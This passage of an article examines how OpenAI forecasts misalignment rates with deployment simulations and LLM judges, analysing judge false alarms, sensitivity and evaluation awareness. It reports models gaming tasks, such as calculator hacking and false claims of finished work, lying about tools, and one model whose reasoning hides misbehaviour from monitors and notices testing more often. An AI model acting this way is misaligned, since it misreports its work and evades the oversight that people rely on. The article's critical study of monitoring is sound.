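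Using newer conversations may reduce the other source of error. The typical failure rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, which suggests replaying the last few weeks of traffic instead of several months. But OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those months, so users were not the only cause of the variation.

### WildChat as a substitute for private data

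Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people shared in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production data. They were right about which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

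Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. When the judge was not shown the chain of thought, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference could have been due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report a more serious weakness in forecasting failures connected with tools and longer tasks. For six such kinds of failure, including calculator hacking and false claims to have finished the work, the forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains little tool use and few longer tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

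Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 judge which replies were misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same bias. Outsiders also cannot check how well WildChat predicts a company's failure rates without that company's production data.

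### How a wrong judge can produce an accurate forecast

The same judge produces both the predicted and the measured failure rates. Comparing them after release therefore tests whether the simulation predicted the judge's results on real traffic, but not whether those results are correct.

Suppose a new model fails in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In 100,000 simulated replies, the judge flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 100 (0.1%) of the 99,990 sound replies, so the forecast is 109 failures. After release, the judge makes the same errors on real replies and flags 109 per 100,000 again. The forecast matches the measured rate, but both are about eleven times the true rate.

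False alarms also hide changes between models.

| True failures per 100,000 replies | Failures the judge reports | Change in the reported rate from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 109 | – |
| 20 | 118 | 8% |
| 50 | 145 | 33% |
| 100 | 190 | 74% |

If the new model failed five times as often as the old one, the reported rate would rise by only a third. In OpenAI's analysis, that type of failure would count as barely changed.

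The reported rates limit how many false alarms the judges can have raised. GPT-5.4's rate for self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000, so the judge's specificity was at least 99.996% even if every flag was wrong. The reported rate was above 109 per 100,000 for five kinds of failure (sexual content, fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, false claims of finished work and lying about tools), so a judge as inaccurate as the one in the example could have produced those rates. A low reported rate doesn't show how many failures a judge missed. If the judge for self-harm caught only one failure in ten, the true rate would be several times higher than 3.7 unless most flags were false alarms, and the forecast could still have been accurate.

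The judge can flag the same number of replies before and after release even if the true failure rate has changed. The 109 flags before release might be 9 failures and 100 false alarms, while the 109 after it are 27 failures and 82 false alarms, because real users get fewer of the harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags. With a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate would be 10 before release and 30 after.

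A judge can also make a good simulation look bad. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms about fabricated facts, and may affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently. For example, a judge might see a placeholder in place of a name and wrongly flag the model for making something up.

### OpenAI's evidence about its judges

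Williams and colleagues say that they reused judges OpenAI had "previously validated" for its system cards, and that accurate rates depend on accurate judges. They do not report any judge's sensitivity or specificity. OpenAI adds in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that its labels may be imprecise for rare failures and that the judge for fabricated facts is known to have lower precision. The simulation did worse than the old rates in the comparison because of the fabricated facts category, so that result may partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

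OpenAI gives more detail about a different judge, which monitors its employees' use of coding agents and rates misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Staff had labelled 21 real transcripts as severity 3, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The judge rated each transcript ten times and gave at least a 3 in 97.6% of the ratings. The ratings cover only 21 transcripts, so even if the judge had caught all of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 84%. On 63 borderline cases, it gave at least a 3 in 69% of ratings and at least a 2 in 98%.

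OpenAI also tested how well this judge would detect a kind of misbehaviour not described in its instructions. When the team removed the relevant category, the judge still rated 95% of severity-3 behaviour as at least a 2, but less than half as a 3. People mainly reviewed transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed more than half of such cases. OpenAI was developing further checks to flag unusual cases with lower ratings for review.

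Williams and colleagues report that Deployment Simulation's automated search for new failures would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, and that it found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic. They infer from the second result that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This inference assumes that the search finds every new failure with at least ten examples in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is one fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about.

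### What independent labels would add

Having people label the judge's flags independently would show how many are right. In the example with a true rate of 10 per 100,000, the judge would flag about 763 of 700,000 real replies. If people reviewed a random 200 of those flags without relying on the judge's reasoning, they would find about 17 real failures, or 8%, give or take 4 points. This would lower the estimate from 109 to roughly 9 detected failures per 100,000 replies. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 17 hours.

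Reviewers should check the same number of flags from the simulation. If a similar share of them is correct, the forecast was accurate about detected failures as well as about flags. If the shares differ, the two flag rates matched partly by luck.

Misses are harder to measure because they are rare. The judge would pass only about 7 real failures among more than 699,000 replies, so the team would need a second signal, such as users' complaints, to find them. Even then, a reviewer who sees only the conversation may not be able to tell whether a model knew a claim was false.

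### Use in later system cards

OpenAI had used early versions of the method in its system cards before June 2026. The GPT-5.6 card, published in July, was the first after the paper and applied the method to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. OpenAI now compares the new model's simulation with a simulation of the old model instead of the old model's real traffic, so that flaws shared by both simulations largely cancel out. This comparison doesn't remove the judge's false alarms, which would still make a real change look smaller.

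The simulations predicted about the same amount of disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI also reported that two forms of misalignment had become less common. It tested each change at a 10% significance level without adjusting for the number of tests, so if it again tracked about 20 kinds of failure, up to two of these four changes could easily be due to chance.

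To check the environment, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 in April, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

The harassment forecasts suggest how much such changes can matter. OpenAI forecast 56 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. But it found no significant difference in harassment when it ran both models through the new simulation, so most of the drop must come from changes in the measurement or the traffic rather than from a better model. To check its forecasts, a team has to keep the old simulation and judges running until it has the results, even if it has already built better ones.

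OpenAI has also simulated its employees' use of coding agents, which is harder because the agents edit files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this for real could cause the harm that the developers want to predict, so another model imitates the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues gave that model the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge trying to identify the real work then chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without these aids.

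OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. The monitoring judge flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the judge relies on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. If the judge caught 90% of Sol's severity-3 actions but only 42% of Astra's, the number of flags would fall by about half with no improvement in behaviour. Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely, because OpenAI also found that many highly destructive actions are obvious without the reasoning. A smaller drop could still account for part of the difference.

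Astra also seemed to notice the simulation more often. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down, so this result does not rule out that awareness contributed to the difference.

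People could read all 107 flagged attempts to see how many flags were right. To look for misses, they could start with the roughly 7,400 Astra tasks that the judge rated 1 or 2, because the earlier version of this judge often gave borderline cases a 2 instead of a 3. They would need to check a sample of Sol's tasks the same way, in case the judge's error rates differ between the two models.
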